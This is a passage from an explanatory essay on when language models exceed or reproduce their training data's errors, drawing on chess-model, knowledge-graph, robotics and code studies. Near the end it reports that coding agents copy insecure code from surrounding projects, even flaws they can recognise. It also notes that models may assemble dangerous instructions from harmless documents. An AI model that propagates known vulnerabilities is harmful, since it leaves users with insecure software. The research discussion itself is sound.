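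The models therefore favoured popular mistakes, but far from always. Some of the overlap could arise without copying, because good test writers choose plausible wrong options. Kalai and colleagues likewise showed that a model can make errors that its training data doesn't contain. The students in the study were also not the models' demonstrators, so nobody knows whether the popular mistakes outnumbered the right answers in the training text. All three studies make it unlikely that models' errors are random, but none shows that a model gives a false answer because false answers outnumber true ones in its training data.

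Shared errors may be an even bigger problem when the demonstrators are AI models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one model was right. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, although weighting weak and strong models equally may also have contributed.

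Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a similar problem when models judge other models' work. The errors of ten AI judges had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. A standard formula from survey statistics converts n correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1) × correlation]

With ten judges, this gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including ones from different companies. A developer who trains a model on answers from ten other models may therefore get much less variety than ten independent models would provide. The formula measures how much information the votes contain, not whether their most common answer is right, so the developer would still have to check individual questions for shared mistakes.

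### When people write about what they know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, also doubt that errors are usually independent, because people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it. They describe another way for a model to beat its demonstrators, which they call skill selection. A lawyer is more likely to comment on law than on cryptography, so lawyers write a large part of the text about law. A model that copies this text mostly imitates lawyers on questions about law and cryptographers on questions about cryptography. Skill selection can work at temperature 1. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each demonstrator supplies the same share of answers to every question.

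Take two demonstrators, a and b. For a question x, let r_a and r_b be their expected rewards, and let g_a and g_b be the shares of the training answers that each of them wrote, so that g_a + g_b = 1. A model that matches the data has an expected reward of

r_model = g_a × r_a + g_b × r_b

Subtracting r_a gives the model's lead over demonstrator a on that question, which is g_b × (r_b − r_a). The model gains on a where b is better, in proportion to how much b writes there. To beat both people over all the test questions, it has to satisfy two conditions:

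average of g_b × (r_b − r_a) > 0

average of g_a × (r_a − r_b) > 0

Abreu and colleagues add these together to get their theorem:

average of (r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b) > 0

Under this condition, the person who writes more about a question should, on the whole, be better at it. The condition is necessary because the sum is positive whenever both averages are, but it is not sufficient because the sum can also be positive when one average is negative.

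Suppose demonstrator a is right 90 percent of the time on every question, b is right 50 percent of the time, and a writes 90 percent of the text on every topic. The combined condition holds, since 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. But the model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 percent of the time, which is worse than a. Abreu and colleagues describe their condition as a correlation between writing more and being better. This example has no such correlation, because neither quantity varies between questions. A developer would have to check the two original conditions separately.

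Both hold if each person is better on part of the material. Suppose two people are each right 90 percent of the time on their own half of the topics and 50 percent of the time on the other half, and each writes 90 percent of the text on their own half. Each would be right 70 percent of the time across all topics. The sampled model is right 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86 percent of the time on either half.

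The benefit depends on how closely people keep to their own subjects:

| Share of text on each half by the person who knows it | Sampled model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 54 percent |
| 50 percent | 70 percent |
| 90 percent | 86 percent |
| 100 percent | 90 percent |

At 50 percent, what people write about is unrelated to what they know, and the model only matches its demonstrators. Below 50 percent, people write mostly about what they don't know, and the model is worse than either demonstrator. Skill selection alone can't take the model above 90 percent, because on any single question a sampled model still averages the people who wrote about it.

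Unlike denoising, skill selection suppresses nothing. The training text in the example is itself 86 percent right, and the model matches it. The model beats its demonstrators because they are tested on subjects they rarely write about. The same could happen in the running example if each of two authors again writes 90 percent of their text on their own half of the topics, and gives bad answers 0.1 percent of the time on that half and 9.1 percent of the time on the other. Then 1 percent of the data would be bad, but each author would answer badly 4.6 percent of the time over all topics. A model that reproduced the data's 1 percent rate would be far safer than either author, though it would be no safer than the data.

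Skill selection can also change which answer wins under argmax, because the vote counts pieces of text, not people. Suppose 90 out of 100 people believe a myth and the other ten are specialists who know better. If everyone writes one answer, the myth gets 90 percent of the vote. If the specialists write 20 answers each and the others still write one, the right answer gets 200 votes out of 290, or 69 percent, and argmax always picks it. If one believer then posted the myth 300 times, the myth would win again.

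Abreu and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that people who write often about a subject know more about it, but they don't measure how often this is true. It seems likely for case law or cryptography, but less likely for diets and home remedies, which people with no training also write about a great deal.

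## Experiments in which models outperform their training data

The theorems about voting and skill selection show what a model could gain from its demonstrators under stated assumptions, while experiments can measure how much trained models gain in practice.

### Chess models trained on weaker players

Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on chess, where players have numerical ratings. They used games from Lichess, an online chess server that rates players with Glicko-2. As a rough guide, under the older Elo formula, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 percent of the available points, counting a draw as half a point, and one rated 450 points above should score about 93 percent.

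The dataset held about a billion chess games from January to October 2023. The researchers trained transformers with 50 million parameters on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500, and named each model after its rating cap (e.g. ChessFormer 1000). The models learned to predict the next character in written game records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6". These records include the moves and the result but no ratings. The models receive no board positions or rules, so they have to infer each position from the moves. A model that can't produce a legal move in five attempts loses the game.

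The researchers rated the models by having them play Stockfish, a very strong chess program with adjustable levels. To establish ratings for Stockfish levels 1, 3 and 5, they first had those levels play several hundred games on Lichess against three versions of Maia, a program that imitates human players. The resulting ratings were 1552, 1842 and 2142, with reported margins of 45 to 59 points. Each ChessFormer then played 100 games against each level.

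ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 reached a rating of around 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, which is almost argmax, but ChessFormer 1500 did not exceed its cap. The first two models beat their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played against Stockfish level 1 at a temperature of 0.001. For each of its moves, about 38 per game, they sampled 100 moves from the model in the same position at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the probability of winning after each move. They did the same for a temperature of 0.75.

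| Temperature | Average probability of winning | Stockfish's best move | One of its top three | One of its top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 percent | 22.6 percent | 44.0 percent | 56.3 percent |
| 0.75 | 38.8 percent | 25.1 percent | 47.8 percent | 60.4 percent |
| 0.001 | 40.0 percent | 29.6 percent | 54.3 percent | 66.9 percent |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 added 2.15 percentage points to the probability of winning on an average move. In a few positions the gain was more than 5 points, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to such positions. In one of their examples, White has pinned Black's rook against the queen, and all but one of Black's moves lose a lot of material. As the temperature falls, the model converges on the move that saves Black. This fits their view that weak players lose games through occasional blunders.

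Some of the errors that low temperature removes probably come from the model rather than its training data. A small model that has to reconstruct the board from text will sometimes get a piece's position wrong, and the resulting blunders may not resemble anything in the training games. But removing these errors can't by itself explain how a model beat its cap, because it would only make the model play about as well as its demonstrators do on average.

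### How far to trust the ratings

Most of the 300 games provide little information about the model's strength. If ChessFormer 1000's true rating is 1450, the approximate figure that Zhang and colleagues give at one point, then by the Elo formula it should score about 36 points out of 100 against level 1, 9 or 10 against level 3, and only 2 against level 5. A somewhat stronger or weaker model would get nearly the same result against level 5. With scores like these, chance alone makes the estimated rating uncertain by about 60 Elo points either way, and any error in Stockfish's own ratings adds to that.

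This is small compared with the 450 points by which ChessFormer 1000 beat its cap, and ChessFormer 1300's lead of about 200 points also looks too big to be luck. It is less certain that ChessFormer 1500 failed to beat its cap, because if its true strength were 1550, a test of this size could easily have missed the lead.

The rule about illegal moves probably doesn't exaggerate the benefit of low temperature either. At T = 0.001, all five attempts will usually give the same move, so the model loses if its most probable move is illegal. At T = 1 the attempts differ, so one of them may well be legal.

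Calibration is a bigger concern, because Lichess keeps separate ratings for different speeds of play. The version of Maia trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1199 has had Lichess ratings of 1582 in classical, the slowest of the three speeds, 1502 in rapid and 1459 in blitz, the fastest. A cap based on one speed therefore isn't strictly comparable with a rating earned at another. A bot's rating can also depend on who plays against it. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), which rated a different chess transformer on Lichess, warns that its researchers couldn't control who played the model, which may have biased its rating.

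A more basic problem is that transcendence means outperforming the best demonstrator, who may be stronger than the rating cap. A rating is only an estimate from past results. Someone who is improving quickly may play at a level of 1200 while still rated 1000, and among so many players some must be much better than their ratings. But someone who truly played at 1450 would win nearly every game against people rated 1000 and soon rise above the cap, so such players can't have contributed a large share of the games. I think ChessFormer 1000 almost certainly plays better than nearly all of the people it learned from, but nobody has shown that it plays better than all of them.

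### Did too little variety hold back the third model?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ChessFormer 1500 failed because its training games were too alike. In their account, a player rated 1000 is like a player rated 1500 who makes scattered mistakes, so a vote among many 1000-rated players can recover play at the 1500 level. A vote among 1500-rated players gains much less, because they differ from 2000-rated players by more than scattered mistakes.

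They support this by measuring how much players' moves varied. From each dataset they sampled a million games and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves, which left about 3,000 per dataset. For each position they calculated the entropy of the moves and divided it by the logarithm of the number of legal moves, which gives 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The average normalised entropy was highest for the dataset capped at 1000, lower for 1300 and lowest for 1500.

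These measurements fit the explanation but don't test it. As the cap rises, the players make fewer errors and agree more often, but the cap also becomes harder to beat. The results would look much the same if a model of this size, playing without a board, couldn't get far beyond 1500 whatever it learned from. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could train a larger model on the same games, or hold the cap at 1500 and vary how many different players contributed.

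The measure also has two weaknesses. First, most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the measure covers openings, early middlegames and some endgames, but misses most of the complicated positions where people blunder. Second, it counts all disagreement, even between good moves. If a position has 20 legal moves and players split evenly between two equally good ones, the score is 0.23, although voting between those moves would not improve play.

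Zhang and colleagues used a toy problem to come closer to a controlled test. Five simulated experts sorted random points into ten classes, each using a distorted copy of the correct rule, and a simple model learned from 10,000 of their labels. The model beat the best expert when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. But larger distortions make the experts both less alike and less accurate, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety either.

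### Maia, an earlier imitator

Maia, the closest thing to a replication of the chess result, predates that study. CSSLab (2020), a research group at the University of Toronto, trained nine versions of Maia on 12 million games each, with each version learning from players in one 100-point rating range, from 1100–1199 up to 1900–1999. Strong chess programs normally search through possible continuations before they move, but *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) explains that Maia only predicts what a person would play, without searching.

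Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that every version of Maia plays better than the players in its training range. They compare Maia 1100 to a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. CSSLab likewise says on *maia chess*, the page for the models' code, that Maia makes the "average move" of a player at its level, which presumably means the most common move, since moves can't be averaged. Maia 1100's Lichess ratings are at least 260 points above the top of its training range.

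Maia 1100 also predicts the moves of players rated around 1100 better than those of players of other strengths. It can both predict these players and beat them because it chooses the most common move. If 50 percent of players make a sensible move and the rest are split among ten different mistakes, the sensible move is the best prediction for any one player and is also better than what half of them play.

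Maia weakens the diversity explanation for ChessFormer 1500. If Anderson and colleagues are right that every version of Maia plays above the rating range it was trained on, then players rated 1500 to 1599, and even 1900 to 1999, still make enough scattered mistakes that a model can play better by avoiding them. The comparison is inexact because Maia is given the board position and each version learned from a narrow range of players, while ChessFormer 1500 learned from everyone below its cap. The announcement also offers the committee explanation without testing it. Still, a limit on what ChessFormer could learn seems at least as likely as a lack of variety in its games.

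### Voting on invented facts

Nobody knows exactly how good the best player in a chess dataset is. Abreu and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the demonstrators. They started with a knowledge graph, a network in which each link states a fact relating two things, such as a person and a birthplace. They took its structure from real data but had a language model replace the names with fictional ones, so no model could know the answers in advance.

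In the first experiment, each simulated demonstrator had its own copy of the graph. Each fact in a copy was correct with a fixed probability, called the coverage. Incorrect facts had one name swapped for another of the same type, so a wrong birthplace was still a place. The demonstrators wrote paragraphs of sentences like "The birthplace of X is Y". Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10 million such samples and tested whether it could complete the true facts.

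The model was trained on statements from 100 demonstrators who each knew 20 percent of the facts, so about 80 percent of the statements about a typical fact were wrong. It got more than 80 percent of the facts right under greedy decoding, but close to 20 percent at temperature 1. Whether the same trained model mostly repeated falsehoods or mostly avoided them therefore depended on the decoding setting.

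The number of demonstrators matters because the right answer wins a vote outright only if more than one of them gives it. Suppose there are five demonstrators, each right 20 percent of the time, and no two wrong answers are ever the same. The chance that at least two of them know a given fact is 26 percent. If exactly one knows it, the right answer ties with four different errors. If ties are broken at random, the vote is right about 34 percent of the time. With 100 demonstrators, the right answer gets about 20 votes and the wrong ones usually get far fewer each.

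This experiment is cleaner than the chess study because Abreu and colleagues set the demonstrators' ability, and the model exceeded it by a factor of four. It shows that fine-tuning and greedy decoding can together act as a vote. The researchers designed the errors to be independent, so the experiment can't show whether people's errors are scattered enough for the vote to work.

### Specialists, and facts that nobody knew

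The second experiment tested skill selection, where demonstrators write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 areas and gave each demonstrator different accuracy in different areas, with an overall coverage of 1 or 10 percent. A setting called α controlled how closely people kept to their own subjects. A demonstrator with accuracy s in an area wrote down a fact from that area with probability

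α × s + (1 − α)

At α = 1, demonstrators never write about an area in which they know nothing, but at α = 0.8 they still write down 20 percent of the facts they come across there. Suppose that for each fact, one demonstrator in 100 is a perfect specialist and the other 99 know nothing. At α = 0.8, there are about 20 wrong statements (99 × 0.2) for each right one. The number falls to about one at α = 0.99 and to zero at α = 1.

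Abreu and colleagues varied α between 0.8 and 1. Accuracy rose with α, and with enough demonstrators it was nearly perfect at both levels of coverage. Abreu and colleagues conclude that skill selection lets a model outperform its sources even when non-experts share misconceptions. The experiment only weakly supports the claim about misconceptions, because each demonstrator's wrong facts were still random replacements. A vote among the demonstrators could have removed many of these errors without help from specialists. A harder test would give all the non-experts the same wrong answer.

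In the third experiment, no demonstrator knew the answer. Suppose one person knows who wrote a certain song, and another knows where that songwriter was born. Neither can say where the writer of the song was born, but someone with both facts could. Abreu and colleagues call a model's ability to combine facts this way skill generalisation. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts, all true this time. They also included 80,000 combined facts that individual demonstrators did know, to teach the model the form of the answer.

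| Method | Accuracy on combinations that no demonstrator knew |
|---|---|
| Best simple shortcut, such as naming the most frequent answer of the right type | 20 percent |
| Standard training | 34 percent |
| Single facts reworded in several ways | 37 percent |
| Model writes out the intermediate step | over 60 percent |

The model could recall nearly all the individual facts, so its difficulty was in combining them. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of training examples that combined facts, but the demonstrators' knowledge contained only a limited number of these combinations. Rewording them made no difference. Writing out the intermediate step helps because the model then needs only one fact at a time, and each fact was known to at least one demonstrator.

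A model that combines information from separate documents can produce answers that no demonstrator gave, whereas voting can only choose among the demonstrators' answers. A developer could therefore remove every document that contains a dangerous instruction and still have a model that assembles the instruction from harmless documents. The model would then show a bad behaviour that never appeared in its training data.

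### Reading comprehension

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the effect of temperature in ordinary language. They tested several pretrained models, with 163 million to 7 billion parameters, on SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They scored the answers by exact match, by word overlap, and by asking another language model whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. All three scores matter because a correct answer may not use the expected words.

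Lower temperatures improved the results on these short questions, which each have one correct answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for denoising outside chess, but it is much weaker evidence than the chess games. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps any model whose most likely answer is usually right, whether its errors come from people or from its own limits. Nobody measured how well the people who wrote the models' training text would have done on the test, so it doesn't show that the models outperformed them.

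### Demonstrators of mixed quality

Robotics researchers face a similar problem when they train a machine on demonstrations from people of varying skill. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied it in *Imitating the Imperfect*, using four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk. They created six demonstrators, each of which mixed actions from a good controller with actions from a half-trained one. The share of good actions ranged from 10 to 90 percent in one version and from 5 to 15 percent in a harder one.

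Plain imitation did worse than the average of its training data in all eight combinations of task and version. On the walking task in the first version, the dataset's average reward was 3,097 and the imitator's was 308. A perfect imitator should match the average in an idealised task with a single choice, but these tasks take many steps. The imitator probably fell short because small slips led it into situations that no demonstrator had been in, where it had nothing to copy.

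A vote would not have helped much in the harder version, because all six demonstrators drew their bad actions from the same poor controller, and those actions outnumbered the good ones nine to one. Pan and colleagues instead used their knowledge of which demonstrator took each action. Suppose one demonstrator takes good actions 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent, and both supply the same amount of data. The first then supplies nine out of ten good actions, and the second supplies nine out of ten bad ones. A model that learns to guess who took an action can use this difference to sort the actions into two groups.

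The system can't identify which group of actions is good, so Pan and colleagues asked an expert about five actions, and found that asking about one would have been nearly enough. The system was then trained in the simulator, with its estimate of each action's quality as the reward. It beat the dataset's average in seven of the eight cases. In the harder version, the demonstrators were all similarly bad, and at first only 43 to 79 percent of the actions the system classed as good were good. After training and re-sorting, this rose to between 88 and nearly 100 percent.

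The result depends on favourable conditions. Only two controllers produced all the data, and Pan and colleagues set the share of actions to trust at the true average share of good ones, which a developer would rarely know. Still, the approach suggests a way to handle the running example if ten authors had written all the bad answers. If each answer carried its author's name, the bad answers would form a recognisable group, and experts could identify which group to remove by checking a few answers.

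In *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Yong and Sun (2025) scattered errors through demonstrations of a robot arm picking up an object. They added random noise to 20 percent of the recorded situations and, separately, to 20 percent of the actions. A model trained to imitate the noisy demonstrations succeeded 44 percent of the time. Combining five such models raised this only to 51 percent, perhaps because all five had learned from the same noisy data. When the researchers identified and repaired suspicious records before training, a single model succeeded 91 percent of the time. The gains were smaller on other tasks, for example from 46 to 52 percent for turning a block in a robotic hand.

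Their work also shows that treating rare actions as errors can be dangerous. Most of the recorded actions move the arm, and only a few close the gripper on the object, but the robot can't do the task without those few. The researchers therefore compared each record with similar ones instead of removing whatever was rare overall. Success also depended on how much of the data they trusted. Trusting half of it gave the 91 percent success rate, while trusting 40 percent cut success to 33 percent and trusting 30 percent cut it to 3 percent. In the running example, a method that suppressed everything unusual could remove not only the dangerous doses but also the rare answer that tells someone with a sudden, severe headache to go to hospital.

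### What a higher rating leaves open

Zhang and colleagues expect that people worried about superintelligent AI may cite their chess result as evidence of a threat, and they argue against this interpretation. They say they have evidence that low temperature removes errors, but not that it produces new abstract reasoning. Their theory also assumes that the games a model plays resemble those in its training data, so it does not apply to reasoning in new situations.

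The result is also weak evidence of safety, because a rating averages over games and can hide a rare disaster. Suppose a model would otherwise score 50 percent against some opponent, but one in every 1,000 of its moves loses the game at once. If it plays 38 moves per game, this happens in about 4 percent of games, which lowers its score to 48 percent and its rating by about 13 points. A test with an uncertainty of 60 points could not detect that drop.

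If the model blundered on one move in 100, the rate of bad answers in the running example, it would throw away 32 percent of its games and lose about 114 rating points. That is about a quarter of the 450 points that ChessFormer 1000 gained over its cap. A model could therefore learn to blunder at this rate and still be far stronger than the players it learned from.

Maia shows that a model can play better than the people it learned from and still repeat their blunders. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it for nothing, Maia predicts that exact move more than 25 percent of the time, according to Anderson and colleagues. In one position, the versions for players rated below about 1500 predict a tempting but wrong pawn move, while those for stronger players predict something else. Maia Chess, the project's website, still says that the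 program makes many of the same mistakes as people. Like a majority vote among 1100-rated players, a model can avoid blunders that only a few of them would make but still repeat those that tempt most of them.

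## Behaviour that is rare overall but common in some contexts

A blunder that tempts most players in one position may be very rare in chess as a whole. Bad answers in training data can also be concentrated in certain contexts. A model that matches its training data will then give bad answers in each context as often as they appear there in the data, and that rate can be far from the overall 1 percent.

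Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs in the running example come from a website that sells miracle cures, and that 900 of the site's answers are bad. The other 99,000 pairs contain the remaining 100 bad answers. Each text begins with the name of its website, so the model can tell the contexts apart. If every answer is again a single token, either "good" or "bad", a model that has learned these frequencies gives bad answers at the following rates:

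| Context | Pairs | Bad answers in the data | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miracle-cure site | 1,000 | 900 | 90 percent | 98.8 percent | 100 percent |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 100 | 0.1 percent | about one in a million | 0 |
| Overall | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 percent | 0.99 percent | 1 percent |

Argmax removes the 100 bad answers that came from ordinary contexts but replaces the miracle-cure site's 100 good answers with bad ones, so the overall rate is the same as at T = 1. A developer who tracked only that rate would conclude that the change in decoding made no difference, although most users are now much safer and a few are worse off.

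Likelihood training rewards a model for using the site's name. A model that ignores the name and always gives "bad" a probability of 1 percent has an average penalty of 0.056 nats, compared with 0.011 nats for a model that uses the name.

### Bad authors and bad moments

Often no label identifies the source, and the only evidence about the author is the text so far. Suppose that 1 percent of authors act badly at half of their steps, where a step might be a chess move or a sentence, and that the other 99 percent do so once in a thousand steps. If the first step of a new text is bad, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, gives

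P(bad author | bad first step) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

One bad step raises the probability that the author is bad from 1 percent to about 83 percent, and the probability that the next step is bad from 0.6 percent to 42 percent. If every author instead had the same 0.6 percent rate of bad steps, one bad step would give no information about the author, and the next step would still be bad 0.6 percent of the time.

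Good steps are also evidence about the author. After ten in a row, the probability of a bad author is about one in 100,000, and a bad step then raises it to only 0.5 percent. If a model updates correctly on the evidence, a mistake in the opening line should therefore affect it much more than the same mistake on the second page.

Over long outputs, bad moments and bad authors produce very different patterns from the same average. These are the figures for texts of 50 steps, sampled at T = 1:

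| | Every author has bad moments | A few authors are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of bad steps | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Texts with at least one bad step | 26 percent | 6 percent |
| Texts with ten or more bad steps | practically none | 1 percent |

When a few authors are bad, most texts are clean, but about one in a hundred is bad throughout. Someone who checked one random step from each text couldn't distinguish this from the case where every author occasionally behaves badly.

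In this example, argmax would always pick the good step, even after several bad ones, because the probability of another bad step never exceeds 50 percent. The result changes if 90 percent of the bad authors' steps are bad, which also brings the overall rate to 1 percent, as in the running example.

| Probability that the next step is bad | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start of a text | 1 percent | 0.01 percent | 0 |
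| After a bad first step | 81 percent | 95 percent | 100 percent |

Low temperature therefore makes the behaviour less likely before the first bad step, when the good option is more probable, and more likely afterwards, when the bad option is more probable. In this example, a model under argmax would never take the first bad step itself, but the step can come from a user's message, a document the model has to continue, or something the model wrote earlier at a higher temperature.

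### Do models infer who is writing?

The calculation assumes that a model infers something about the author from the text. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models do this in a limited sense. To predict the next word, a model can infer properties of the agent who probably produced the text so far, such as goals and beliefs, and these then influence what it writes. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) makes a more formal version of this argument for simple artificial text. It shows that a model can learn from examples in its prompt if its training data is a mixture of sources, and interprets this as implicit inference of a hidden concept behind the text. An author's reliability could be one such concept.

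Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, apply the idea to true and false statements. They suggest that truthful sources share features of style and content, and that a model can learn these as a truthful "persona". In support of this, they could predict from a model's internal state, before it answered, whether its answer would be truthful. Fine-tuning a model on one set of facts also made it more truthful about other topics, which would be hard to explain if it had learned only the individual facts.

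Chess is a more direct test, because players have ratings. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained small transformers on 16 million Lichess games, written as text without ratings. He trained a simple classifier to guess from a model's internal activity whether a player was rated below 1550 or above 2050. The classifier was right 90.5 percent of the time, compared with 69.3 percent for the same classifier on an untrained network. The model had apparently learned to estimate skill because this helps predict moves.

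Karvonen also computed a "skill vector", the average difference in the model's internal activity between games by strong players and games by weak ones. He could add this vector to the model's activity during play or subtract it. The table shows the share of points that the larger model won against the weakest level of Stockfish:

| | Normal start | After 20 random moves |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 69.6 percent | 16.7 percent |
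| Skill vector added | 72.3 percent | 43.2 percent |
| Skill vector subtracted | 11.9 percent | 5.9 percent |

The model played much worse after random moves. It may have been predicting what weak players would do next, since only very weak players reach such positions. The skill classifier labelled 99.4 percent of these games as low-skill, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the model may play random positions badly because they are unlike anything in the training games.

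Both explanations are probably partly right. Adding the skill vector restored half of the lost points, so the model was able to play better in those positions than it did. Unfamiliar positions may account for the other half. The vector made little difference in games with a normal start, so it doesn't seem to improve the model's chess in general.

This complicates the argument that a model acts like a vote among its demonstrators. If a model infers that the players are weak, its most probable move is the one most common among weak players. A vote among them can still remove their scattered blunders, but their typical play is worse than that of the dataset as a whole.

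Models don't use every clue about the author. *ChessGPT* (2023) tested a different chess model by stating the players' rating in the prompt, and the quality of the model's moves hardly changed. The paper suggests that the model may have ignored the rating and learned an average policy. A rating of a few characters may be a weaker signal than 20 terrible moves, or this model may have learned less about skill. Developers can't assume that a model distinguishes contexts just because the information is available.

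The same uncertainty affects attempts to get good behaviour by describing a good author. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers prompting a model with the statement that the writer is a good person, and notes that the model might still, by bad luck, imitate someone who isn't so good but thinks they are. By Bayes' rule, the statement helps only if good authors make it more often than bad ones. If 1 percent of authors are bad and they call themselves good as often as the others, the probability of a bad author remains 1 percent.

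### Code that continues in the same way

Programmers' code often has bugs, and a bug in one function suggests that the next may have bugs too. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) tested whether Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, would write worse code after seeing buggy examples. Each prompt showed three solved problems before a new one, and the solutions were either all correct or each had a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy solutions than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

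According to the paper, the buggy examples being unlike Codex's training data probably doesn't explain much of the result, because public code contains plenty of similar mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which discusses the same result, notes that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy code, but that the improvement with size was smaller than after correct code. It attributes this to the training data, where buggy code is usually followed by more buggy code, so a model that predicts further bugs imitates the data better. Larger models may therefore match more closely how often bugs follow bugs in the data.

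The researchers sampled at T = 0.2, so low temperature alone did not remove the effect. They used no other temperature in this test, so we can't tell whether the low temperature made the effect stronger.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, had models finish programs that already contained a potential bug. A single potential bug cut one model's pass rate by more than half. This is weaker evidence of imitation, because the bug stays in the finished program. A model could write a sensible second half and still fail the tests because it didn't detect the bug in the first half.

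A specific bug can also be common in one place and extremely rare everywhere else. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, collected 546 bugs that developers had later fixed in Java projects. They gave seven models the code up to the faulty line and compared each model's next line with the faulty version and the fixed one. On average, a model wrote about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44 percent were identical to the original mistake, compared with 83 percent for GPT-4o.

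These results are about what conditional frequency matching would predict. A public project's revision history often keeps a file from both before and after a bug fix, with identical code leading up to the faulty line. If the training data contains both versions equally often, a model that matches those frequencies should write the bug half the time. But nobody counted the versions in the models' training data, and bug-prone lines may be harder to write. GPT-4 got 12 percent of bug-prone lines right, compared with 30 percent of ordinary lines.

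Much newer systems also copy flaws from nearby code. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026), Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested models that read and edit a whole project (coding agents), including versions of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents did the same tasks in projects where the existing code was either secure or insecure. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percent lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. In 96 tasks to write a new web application, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by only 3.4 percent, compared with having no neighbouring applications.

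Such results could mean that a model infers that the code's author is careless, or only that it reuses a pattern it has just read. Sun and colleagues' study supports the second explanation. When the neighbouring code had flaws that could not occur in the new task, the new code was hardly less secure. A model imitating a careless programmer should have become careless in other ways too. When the researchers asked the agents to explain flawed code, the agents said in 76.5 percent of cases that they had followed another part of the project. Models' explanations of their own behaviour aren't always reliable, but these are consistent with the other evidence.

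When asked to review their code, the agents also identified the flaw in 69.9 percent of cases, so they often copied a flaw they could recognise. Warnings about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it, and instructions to follow the project's style increased it.

Not every study finds such copying. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, includes an experiment in which models received short functions with or without a vulnerability. The survey concluded that models do not learn vulnerabilities from seeing them in context. The different results may be due to the tasks, because Sun and colleagues' agents worked in projects where the insecure code did nearly the same job as the code they had to write. If models mainly reuse patterns, a flaw should spread more easily when there is an obvious place to reuse it.

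### Mistakes in a model's own output

A model's earlier answers are part of its context, so its own mistakes might lead to further ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the record of earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong.

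Models were less accurate at turn 100 when the record contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed the previous total by the right amount, so an old error carried forward did not count against it. They call the effect self-conditioning. Larger models were more accurate with long error-free records, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. The researchers compare this to a model drifting towards a personality that makes errors, which is similar to inferring that the text has a bad author.

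The effect disappeared in versions of the Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering. Their accuracy was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations, or that the models may rely less on earlier turns because they work out each turn afresh. Removing the earlier turns from the context also helped models that did not reason first, which supports the second explanation without ruling out the first.

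The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), models kept an accurate count over many turns when they only had to add 1 each time, although models of the same family had failed at the running total. The Bayesian calculation is therefore best read as describing a model that imitates its data closely. Post-training can weaken the tendency, but Sun and colleagues still found it in some current systems.

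### Clean examples can strengthen a rare behaviour

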